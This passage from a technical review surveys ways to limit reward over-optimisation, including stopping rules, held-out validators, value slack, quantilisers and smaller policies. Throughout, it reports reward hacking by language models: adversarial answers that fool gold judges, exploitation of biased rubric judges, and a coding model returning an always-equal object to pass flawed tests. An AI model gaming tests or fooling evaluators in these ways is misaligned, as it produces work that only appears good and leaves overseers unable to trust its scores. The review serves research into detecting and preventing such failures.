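The normalised drop height measures how far true reward falls from its peak to its value at full optimisation pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The robot's true reward can range from −1 to 2, so its fall from 1.25 to 1 is a drop height of about 0.08.

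True reward declined in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This share depends on the environments and proxies used, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. True reward tended to peak earlier and fall more when the proxy was further from it.

The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it usually lost some true reward. The table shows the results under maximal causal entropy, and those under Boltzmann rationality were similar.

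| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grid with rewards at the exits | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

The average over all runs was about 26%. The rule gives up a lot of reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward could fall, even though most would still rise. About four-fifths of the runs had no decline to prevent.

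Stopping early did not always help, even in runs where there was a decline. Among those runs, the fitted line for the loss from stopping is 0.39 − 1.86 × drop height. By that line, the loss is zero at a drop height of 0.21, and stopping does more harm than a smaller decline would, though the runs scatter widely around the line. The rule suits a designer for whom any decline would be very harmful, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

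### Choosing when to stop a language model

A language model's visit frequencies cover every text it might write, which is too many to measure, so teams use simpler signals to decide when to stop. They can also save checkpoints, train past the peak in true reward and go back to the best checkpoint. This wastes some computing power but doesn't reduce the final model's true reward.

A held-out reward model is cheap to run, but it needs preference data that could have trained the proxy. Aouad and colleagues' formula, with their earlier example values, implies that using half of 600,000 comparisons for the held-out model lowers the limit on true reward by only about 5%. A strong language model needs no such data but costs more to run. Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic evaluation.

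The team then needs a rule for deciding from the scores when to stop. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping after two consecutive falls and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested this in a simulator of a shared computing platform, where 60% of the runs using reinforcement learning from human feedback peaked and then declined while the rest kept improving. The rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs and only 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through, stopped every declining run but also 64.5% of the improving ones.

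Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The stopping rule almost never ended a run early when it required four consecutive falls.

These results depend on the simulated curves and on an evaluation score that tracks true quality apart from random noise. If true reward is flat and ten evaluations have independent errors, noise alone will trigger the rule by producing two consecutive falls in 77% of runs. Stopping on a plateau does no harm, but the same noise could end a run that is still slowly improving. Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the noise.

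Human ratings can catch problems that automatic scores miss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that too much training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking. But rating 33 checkpoints at about 2,400 comparisons each would take roughly 79,000 comparisons. If true reward has a single peak, a team can rate two checkpoints, discard the part of the run that cannot contain the peak, and repeat. With accurate ratings, this finds the best of the 33 checkpoints after rating only seven, which takes about 17,000 comparisons. The method depends on the single-peak assumption, and the proof of a single peak in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does not cover reinforcement learning.

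A KL budget is the easiest option to implement because most teams already log KL, but choosing its size is difficult. Theory suggests a budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the right value also depends on the model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training without a reference policy led to severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion reached similar KL without immediate collapse. A budget tuned on one model may therefore fail on another from the same family.

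A fixed number of steps is no more reliable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted one known bias in a judge in each of eight experimental settings. Policies never exploited two of the biases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that exploitation of the other six began after 68 to 478 steps. A limit of 60 steps would have prevented all six from being exploited, but it would also have stopped the two harmless runs almost immediately.

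Past runs can help set the limit. *SimHack* (2026) uses 325 training runs on coding problems to build a simulator that predicts when detectable hacking will begin under a new training recipe. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on five real runs of that recipe. The simulator predicts a range of onset times because onset depends on chance as well as on the recipe and the model's initial tendency to hack. An accurate prediction of onset would still not locate the peak.

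*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping early when more of the policy's answers become outliers inside InfoRM, the paper's reward model. This method needs no extra labels but has the same limitation.

### Validators that miss the peak

A validator is a held-out model or judge used to decide when to stop optimising. If it shares some of the proxy's errors, its score will peak after true reward does. Suppose true reward follows the illustrative best-of-n curve d(1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL, and peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats. The score from a validator that misses a quarter of the damage follows d(1 − 0.15d) and peaks at 11 nats, where true reward has fallen to 1.11. If the validator misses half the damage, its score peaks at 25 nats, where true reward has fallen back to zero.

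*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a validator's scores could stay high while the answers were bad. A large gold judge labelled the data for training smaller judges, which were then used to train policies. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell as the training reward rose, so the gold judge would have worked as a validator. When the smaller judges had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the policies learned adversarial answers that fooled the gold judge too. These answers also fooled a different judge model on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, so neither judge's scores would have given a team reason to stop training.

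Using several judges may not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that errors are substantially correlated across models, even those from different providers.

Validators can also rely on the same flawed checklist as the training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong judge scored answers against a list of criteria during training, and a reference panel checked its decisions. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected did not trend upward, so the panel's checks gave no sign of worsening exploitation. However, *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges without the checklist preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

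A validator trained only on the reference policy's answers also becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them, which is when the team most needs accurate scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons from recent checkpoints reduced over-optimisation, though the benefit began to level off after three rounds. The same approach should help a validator, provided that the new labels come from people or from a judge that the policy has not learned to fool.

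### How much a well-timed stop is worth

Early stopping can at best reach the peak of the reward curve, because it changes where optimisation stops and not the curve itself. A rough idea of the peak's position is enough if the curve is flat there. On the illustrative reinforcement-learning curve, which peaks at 7.4 nats, stopping at 5 or 10 nats loses less than 2% of the gain in gold reward, but stopping at 25 loses 28%. When true reward collapses soon after the policy finds an exploit, as Beigi and colleagues saw in coding tasks, the stopping point has to be much more precise.

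Yang and colleagues compare stopping early with changing the reward. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random subset of the grading criteria at each training step, which makes any one criterion harder to exploit. They tested it on medical and science questions. The table gives gold scores for their 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Questions and method | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
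|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in training, the dropout method was ahead of the ordinary run by about 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have gained 3 and 17 points, respectively, over its late average. Those gains are somewhat inflated because the peak was chosen and measured using the same noisy scores. Still, a team that can use the gold judge would benefit more from stopping at the peak than from dropout alone. Dropout's slower decline would help a team without access to the judge. The two methods' peak scores differ little, and each comes from a single run.

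Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems using a weaker model's judgement as the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from less than 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then fell as the reward continued to rise. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions before the weaker model judged them, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak could have prevented the fall, but could not have added the extra 2 points. They consider the stability more valuable than the higher peak, because a team without correct answers to check against cannot tell which checkpoint is best.

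## Accepting good-enough proxy reward

A designer can also leave the search for high proxy reward unrestricted but have the agent accept an option with less proxy reward than it could get. The result then depends on how the agent chooses among the acceptable options. It can use a second objective, a random draw from trusted behaviour, or a softened preference for high scores.

### Value slack with a second objective

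Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) formalised value slack in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their model, a lexicographic Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and several reward functions in order of importance. For example, the driver of a semi-autonomous car cares about travel time and the effort of driving by hand. The planner first finds the best achievable value of the main objective. Then, among all policies that come within a slack δ of that value, it chooses the one that does best on the second objective.

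Suppose a robot has to push a box across a room. The proxy reward counts only time, and the task takes at least 10 units of time. The second objective is to limit damage to a rug.

| Route | Time | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 10 | 10 |
| Over the edge of the rug | 12 | 5 |
| Around the rug | 14 | 0 |
| Through the next room | 20 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot goes straight over the rug. With δ = 5, its trip may take up to 15 units. It can therefore use any of the first three routes, and it goes around the rug. It leaves one unit of slack unused because a longer trip would not reduce the damage further.

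Planning software usually chooses one action at a time, so the original method divides the slack δ among the states. With discount factor γ, the agent may take an action only if that action loses at most η = (1 − γ)δ compared with the best action in that state. Losing η at every step adds up to η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = δ, so the total loss never exceeds the slack. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove a matching limit for agents that learn by trial and error in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the agent tolerates a loss of τ per action, its main reward ends up within τ/(1 − γ) of the best possible.

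The drawback is that the agent can't save its slack for the one decision where it matters. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 5, it may give up only 0.25 in each state. Suppose the robot picks its route at a single fork, where going around the rug takes 4 longer than going straight on (with the times in the table already discounted). The rule forbids the detour however valuable the rug is, even though the total slack would cover it. For this reason, dividing the slack can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy, as Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) note in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. The designer would have to raise δ to 80 for the rule to allow this detour.

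Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein corrected the method in 2015 by measuring slack only once, from the starting state. Their planner solves a series of constrained problems. It first minimises time, giving 10, and then minimises damage subject to an average time of at most 15. With a third objective, it would add a limit on damage and minimise that objective.

The best solution to a constrained problem may be a randomised policy. In an example from Miura and colleagues, one route has a penalty of 0 on the main objective and 1 on the second, and the other route has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3 on the main objective, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, which lowers the expected penalty on the second objective to 0.7. A policy that never randomises must always take the first route, so that penalty stays at 1. The same happens in the rug example.

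| Slack δ | Damage with one fixed route | Average damage with random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 |

Miura and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated search-and-rescue task. As they increased the slack, the older method's results jumped, while the corrected method's results changed gradually. However, random mixing keeps to the limit only on average. With δ = 1, the robot takes 14 units of time on a quarter of its trips and drives straight over the rug on the rest.

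### Testing slack against side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested value slack on side effects that a designer had left out of the agent's model. They used two simulated tasks, each with five layouts of a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can, and pushing it over some surfaces carries a penalty of 5 or 10. In the second, a car loses 1 point for each move at high speed and 2 for each move at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

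The agent doesn't know these penalties at first. It gathers feedback from a person or by exploring, trains a model to predict the penalty of each action, and then plans again with the predicted penalty as its second objective.

To choose the slack, they calculate the least that would avoid side effects altogether:

1. Find the best expected cost of the main task.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect.
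3. Find the best expected cost with the actions that remain.
4. Take the difference as the slack, or report that no finite slack is enough if the task has become impossible.

For a car that makes 20 moves and passes three puddles, slowing down for each puddle raises the cost from 20 to 23, so the estimate is 3. In the box example, the estimate is 4. In the experiments, the estimates were typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

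The agents were then given between 40% and 100% of the estimated slack. As the slack increased, the average side-effect penalty tended to fall, while the cost of the main task changed very little. So in these small worlds, giving up a modest amount of proxy reward reduced side effects that the proxy ignored.

The estimate is the correct minimum when slack is measured from the start, but a planner that divides the slack among states could still reject the safe route, as in the rug example. The planner will also use all its slack for even a trivial benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that raises its slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value to remove a penalty of only 3. A user may well prefer to accept the penalty.

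A simpler alternative is to subtract the predicted penalty, times some weight, from the main reward. This did poorly with a learned penalty model, however much feedback the agent received, but much better with a perfect model, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. Slack therefore seems to work better when the penalties are imperfectly known. It is also easier to set than the weight, because people can more readily say how many extra minutes they would accept than how many minutes avoiding a stain is worth.

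### Quantilisers

A designer who can't write down a second objective may still have examples of acceptable behaviour. A quantiliser (an agent that uses Taylor's sampling slack) can take its top fraction q from a trusted distribution of that behaviour, such as a model that imitates people.

Taylor's safety guarantee has a short proof. Let c(y) be the harm from option y, which is never negative, and let π₀ be the trusted distribution. The quantiliser π makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π₀, so

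Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × Σ π₀(y) c(y).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its level under the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which options are harmful. It reaches this limit when all the harmful options are in the top fraction q.

No rule with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward than the quantiliser. If a rule made some option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, all the harm might come from that option, and the guarantee would fail. Any rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore cap every option at 1/q times its base probability. The quantiliser earns the most proxy reward possible under this cap because it gives the option with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

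Suppose a purchasing assistant ranks plans by predicted savings, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £1,000. The predictions are accurate, except that one plan in 100,000 from the trusted distribution causes an accident costing £1 million. The expected harm under that distribution is therefore £10 per plan.

| q | Gain in predicted savings | Most the expected harm can be | Guaranteed net gain |
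|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £798 | £20 | £778 |
| 10% | £1,755 | £100 | £1,655 |
| 3% | £2,268 | £333 | £1,935 |
| 1% | £2,665 | £1,000 | £1,665 |
| 0.1% | £3,367 | £10,000 | −£6,633 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the savings than the last, but multiplies the possible harm by ten. The guarantee here is best at a q of about 2.5%. An agent that maximised predicted savings might choose the accident every time.

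The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent quantilises each step of a plan separately with q = 10%, a harmful sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Keeping the original limit would require the agent to rank and sample whole plans, which is much harder. The guarantee is also useless if the trusted distribution is already dangerous.

### Random choice when some rewards are false

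*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that receive false rewards in some states. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The paper's quantiliser visits every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is at least a threshold t and stays there.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a fraction c of states give false rewards, and at least a fraction 1 − t of all states pass the threshold. In the worst case, every false state passes and is really worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

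t × (1 − c/(1 − t)).

This lower bound is highest at t = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of states are false (c = 0.001), the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent gets at least about 0.94 of the possible reward. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can end up with almost none.

The result requires that good states are common and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition rarely holds outside toy problems. They also define a quantiliser that doesn't need this condition, but say it requires too much data and computation for practical use.

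A small experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One false tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. There were also one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that mostly takes the action it rates highest, and the softmax agent favours higher-rated actions without always taking the best one. The last column shows what an agent would get by choosing at random among the good tiles and the false one.

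| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, t = 0.2 | Quantiliser, t = 0.8 | Random choice, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser nearly always did far better than the other two agents. With one good tile, the higher threshold did much worse than the lower one, even though both admit the same tiles and should in theory give the same result. This suggests that the implemented agent did not behave quite like the one in the proof. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 at the lower threshold, because each run tended to settle on either a good tile or the worthless one. A company that deployed a single such agent would therefore risk getting one that settles on the worthless tile, although the risk would be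 lower than with the maximiser.

The softmax agent did badly because it randomised over actions. If many actions lead to the false state and only one leads to a good state, a random action will usually reach the false one. A quantiliser that randomises over states is equally likely to choose either one. So randomness alone offers little protection, and the designer has to choose carefully what to randomise over.

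### Setting q from the proxy's reliability

Taylor's guarantee gives a limit on harm for each q but leaves the designer to decide how much harm to expect. Gillen's rule, described earlier, sets q by dividing the proxy's average error on trusted behaviour by the error the designer can tolerate. The rule's weak point is the estimate of the average error. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* cites a classifier of handwritten digits for which theory guarantees an error of at most about 16%, while the actual error is about 1.8%. If a proxy had those figures and the designer could tolerate an average error of 0.5, the guaranteed figure would give q = 32%, which permits 1.1 nats of optimisation, and the actual figure would give q = 3.6%, which permits 3.3 nats. Measuring errors on held-out data gives a tighter estimate but does not cover situations that never occur in the trusted distribution.

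Gillen also considers an agent that represents its uncertainty in more detail, by assigning a probability to each possible true utility function. The best policy for such an agent is sometimes not a quantiliser. If the estimates are too noisy among the highest-scoring options, the agent avoids those options as well as the low-scoring ones.

### Softened best-of-n

These ideas are easy to test on language models, because best-of-n needs no training and the designer can change the selection rule. Soft best-of-n, one of the methods analysed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draws n answers and picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its proxy reward. At λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

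To compare the rules, suppose each answer's proxy reward is its percentile, from 0 to 1. Its true reward equals its proxy reward, except that the top 1% of answers are exploits with a true reward of 0.

| Selection rule | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.51 |
| Soft best-of-64 with λ = 10 | 0.81 |
| Random choice from the top 14% | 0.86 |
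| Random choice from the top 1/64 | 0.36 |
| Random choice between the 90th and 99th percentiles | 0.95 |

Softening improves best-of-64, but only to the level of best-of-9, which uses a seventh of the draws. Here it mostly undoes excessive optimisation. The quantiliser has a slightly higher peak because it treats all high-scoring answers alike, whereas the other rules still give more weight to the very top. But a bad setting hurts it more, and choosing from the top 1/64 is worse than best-of-64. Discarding the highest-scoring answers, as Gillen's more informed agent might, works best if the designer knows where the exploits begin.

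The effect of softening also depends on how far an exploit scores above the other answers. With λ = 10, an exploit that scores 0.01 above 63 equally rated answers is chosen less than 2% of the time, but one that scores 1 above them is chosen 99.7% of the time. A quantiliser uses only rank, so the size of the lead makes no difference.

The same paper introduces best-of-Poisson, which chooses the number of draws at random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, draws that many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For percentile u, averaging the best-of-n density n uⁿ⁻¹ over these values of n gives

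(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)).

This is very close to the exponential tilting that a KL penalty is meant to produce. At equal average proxy reward, their KL divergences from the reference differ by at most 0.007 nats. A team could therefore test different penalty strengths by changing μ, without training a new model each time. The match applies when the proxy reward is a percentile. Raw scores with a few extreme values would tilt the policy differently.

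For best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, the single-peak result mentioned earlier also allows a single trough, so true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, anyone who abandons selection after an early decline would miss the later rise. The paper's tuning algorithm located the peak for all three methods. With soft best-of-n, a small n may be too weak to reach the peak at any λ, and the algorithm then returns the best available setting.

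Choosing n badly can do a lot of damage even if the reward model is accurate on average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, best-of-n loses at least a constant times ε√n, up to a maximum, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. To see where the square root comes from, suppose one bad answer has a reference probability of 1/n and accounts for all of the error. The reward model can then overrate that answer by ε√n while its mean squared error stays at ε², and n draws include the answer at least 63% of the time. If the other answers are worth slightly less than the bad answer's inflated score, best-of-n picks the bad answer whenever it appears.

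| n | Overrating of the bad answer when ε = 0.05 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

Each row describes a different reward model, chosen to be as bad as possible for that n, so the table isn't a forecast for any one model. But a designer who knows only the average error can't rule these cases out.

### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based agents aim for an acceptable result rather than the highest possible one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a set of acceptable totals, such as ten apples or oranges at no more than €1 each. The agent must make its expected totals fall inside that set.

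With a single quantity, the method works roughly as follows. Suppose the target is 10 units and the action the agent would otherwise prefer leads to an expected total of 12. The agent finds a balancing action that leads to 6, then takes the preferred action two-thirds of the time and the balancing action the rest of the time, so the average is 10. Many actions can be combined in this way, so the designer can choose among them for safety, for example by favouring actions close to a default policy or actions that avoid states from which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety criteria, because they are imperfect proxies too.

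An agent can meet such a target on average but miss it every time, as this one does by ending with either 12 or 6. The paper therefore suggests preferring actions that keep the variance low. Its algorithm needs a complete model of a finite world in which no state ever recurs, and the paper tests the algorithm's speed but not its effect on over-optimisation.

### Whether a satisficer still maximises

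The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficer" for an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. The best option also passes, so the agent's restraint again depends on how it chooses among the options that pass. A satisficer that draws options at random from a trusted distribution and takes the first that passes is a quantiliser. If it instead generates options with a powerful optimiser, the first that passes may be extreme.

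Quantilisers have a subtler version of the problem. Gillen concedes that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises, and suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than expected. Taylor's bound already offers some protection. If one trusted plan in a million would create a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 1% chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, though a widely used system could make that many decisions in a day.

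### Whether anything good uses the slack

Giving up proxy reward is pointless if the agent uses the slack to pursue an objective that is no better. In the side-effect experiments, the results depended heavily on this second objective. When people gave exact penalties for randomly chosen actions, 500 answers were enough to reduce side effects substantially. When they objected only to severe side effects, the agent never learned to avoid mild ones. Demonstrations did not always help, because they gave no information about states the demonstrator never visited. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of surface from the robot's description of the world, the robot could no longer tell rug from floor, however much slack it had.

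Supporters can rightly reply that a quantiliser needs no second objective, since the trusted distribution plays that role, but the results then depend on the quality of that distribution. If people's ordinary plans are mediocre, a random choice among the better ones will be decent at best. In Carey's experiments, plain imitation sometimes beat quantilising, which suggests that most of a quantiliser's benefit may come from the trusted behaviour.

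### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers and quantilisers and expects that neither would improve safety enough to justify its drawbacks. The argument for them is that exploits take more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour does, but weaker optimisation also restricts planning and execution everywhere, including where the proxy is good.

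Taylor's bound strengthens this objection because it limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the trusted policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 1% solves it at most 1% of the time. An agent with a reliable way to check solutions could keep trying until it succeeded. A quantiliser with a fixed q therefore loses most of the benefit of search on problems whose answers are rare and easy to verify.

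The best reply is that designers can vary q. They can allow strong optimisation where a program checks the answer, and optimise less where the proxy is a learned estimate of what people want. They can also improve the trusted distribution so that good answers are more common in it. Neither approach helps much with tasks that need exceptional solutions and have no reliable check, which is where over-optimisation is most worrying.

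*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that developers had not tested most of these methods in frontier systems, so its verdict on lost performance is a prediction rather than a measurement. How much performance they lose depends on the alternative. In the example with exploits in the top 1%, choosing from the top 14% yields 0.86, while best-of-64 yields 0.51. Without exploits, the figures would be 0.93 and 0.98. A designer choosing between these two rules should therefore choose from the top 14% if the chance of such exploits is more than about one in seven.

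## Limiting the policy's size and planning horizon

A designer can train a less capable agent by giving it a smaller network, coarser controls or a shorter planning horizon, rather than restraining a more capable one as quantilisers and satisficers do. This works if the weaker agent can learn the intended behaviour but never discovers the exploit. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often that happens.

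### Where more capable policies did worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, and in the video game Riverraid. They varied the policies' capability by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, training for longer, allowing more precise actions, and providing better observations.

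As the networks grew, true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the policy switched to a different behaviour. For example, small policies rewarded for average speed let self-driving cars merge onto the highway, and only larger ones stopped them on the ramp, as described earlier. In the pandemic task, larger policies imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of infection. This kept intensive-care use low and restrictions light on average, but it did political damage that the proxy left out.

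The other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic policy could set its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infection slightly lowered true reward. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered true reward when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying.

Abrupt falls make it hard to choose a safe size by training increasingly large policies and watching the trend. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small trusted policy, which in one task had only four hidden units. The best result was an AUC of 0.89, but each of their three detectors scored below 0.60 on at least one of five tasks.

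However, four of the nine proxies did no harm as policy size increased. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies shot less, but they flew better and survived long enough to score more points. The glucose result also depends on whether the true aim is the patient's health or a low treatment cost. Larger policies lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar and did worse only on cost, because the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more in total than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each.

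### Where size made no difference, or helped

Gao and colleagues compared language-model policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, each optimised against the same proxy. Both policies had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with better answers. Repeating the test with a proxy 250 times as large gave similar results. Choosing the smaller policy as a form of slack would therefore have lowered gold reward without reducing over-optimisation. However, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual trend because it tested only two policy sizes.

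Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller policies over-optimised more. Under the same KL constraints, their 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy than their 6.9-billion-parameter model, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline in win rate.

They also regressed log(π(y)/π₀(y)) on answer length to measure how much of the change in each policy came from length. Length explained a larger share of the variation in smaller models and in models with tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, slack could make a proxy's crudest flaws more prominent. But length can explain a larger share of the change in these policies and still have a smaller total effect. If length accounts for 40% of a small change in one policy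 and 20% of a change ten times as large in another, the first policy has padded its answers less.

A newer test covers a wider range of model sizes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the output's structure and strongly favoured refusals. The other also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model judged which outputs were hacks and whether each was worse than what the tested model produced before reinforcement learning.

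| Policy size, in parameters | Hacked, structure-only reward | Hacked, answer-aware reward | Worse than before, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger policies hacked less under both rewards, but the structure-only reward still made 54.9% of the largest policy's outputs worse. This may be partly because a larger model starts from better answers, which have more room to get worse.

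The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With the DAPO algorithm, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68% across the same sizes. The share of harmless questions that the RLOO policy handled worse than before rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. All the models, including the judge, came from one family, and the models were not compared at equal KL.

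Comparisons between finished products are weaker evidence. The coding agents that Zhao and colleagues compared, for example, differ in much more than size. For this reason, the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from hacking rates across models.

### Easy exploits and difficult ones

Limiting a network's size can prevent an exploit without sacrificing the task if the exploit is harder to learn than the task. Suppose a network needs 5 million parameters to do the task properly and 8 million to find an exploit that earns more proxy reward. A network with 6 million parameters can then learn the task but not the exploit. If the exploit needs only 3 million, every network large enough for the task is also large enough for the exploit.

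A small language model can learn to refuse every question or pad an answer, but other exploits take more skill, such as timing restrictions to keep intensive care half-empty or cheating on a coding test. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on tests with three known flaws and observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to pass them. One exploit returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. In the main run, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests reached 0.86.

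The policy's size also affects different things in different experiments. Pan and colleagues trained control policies for each task, so a small network may have been unable to represent the exploit. A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger one mainly provides a better starting distribution. In DPO and related methods, the policy also serves as the proxy reward model, so shrinking the policy shrinks the proxy too. Since gold reward peaks earlier with smaller proxy models, this could explain why the smallest DPO policies did so badly.

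If difficult exploits are the concern, removing a specific ability might harm performance less than shrinking the whole network. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to judging correctness, predicting what the tests would accept and reasoning about exploits. Suppressing all three lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without the tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, the suppression also increased ordinary failures, and they do not consider it a clean remedy.

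### Why a safe proxy may need many bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to limit capability. They model an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for that policy to be safe.

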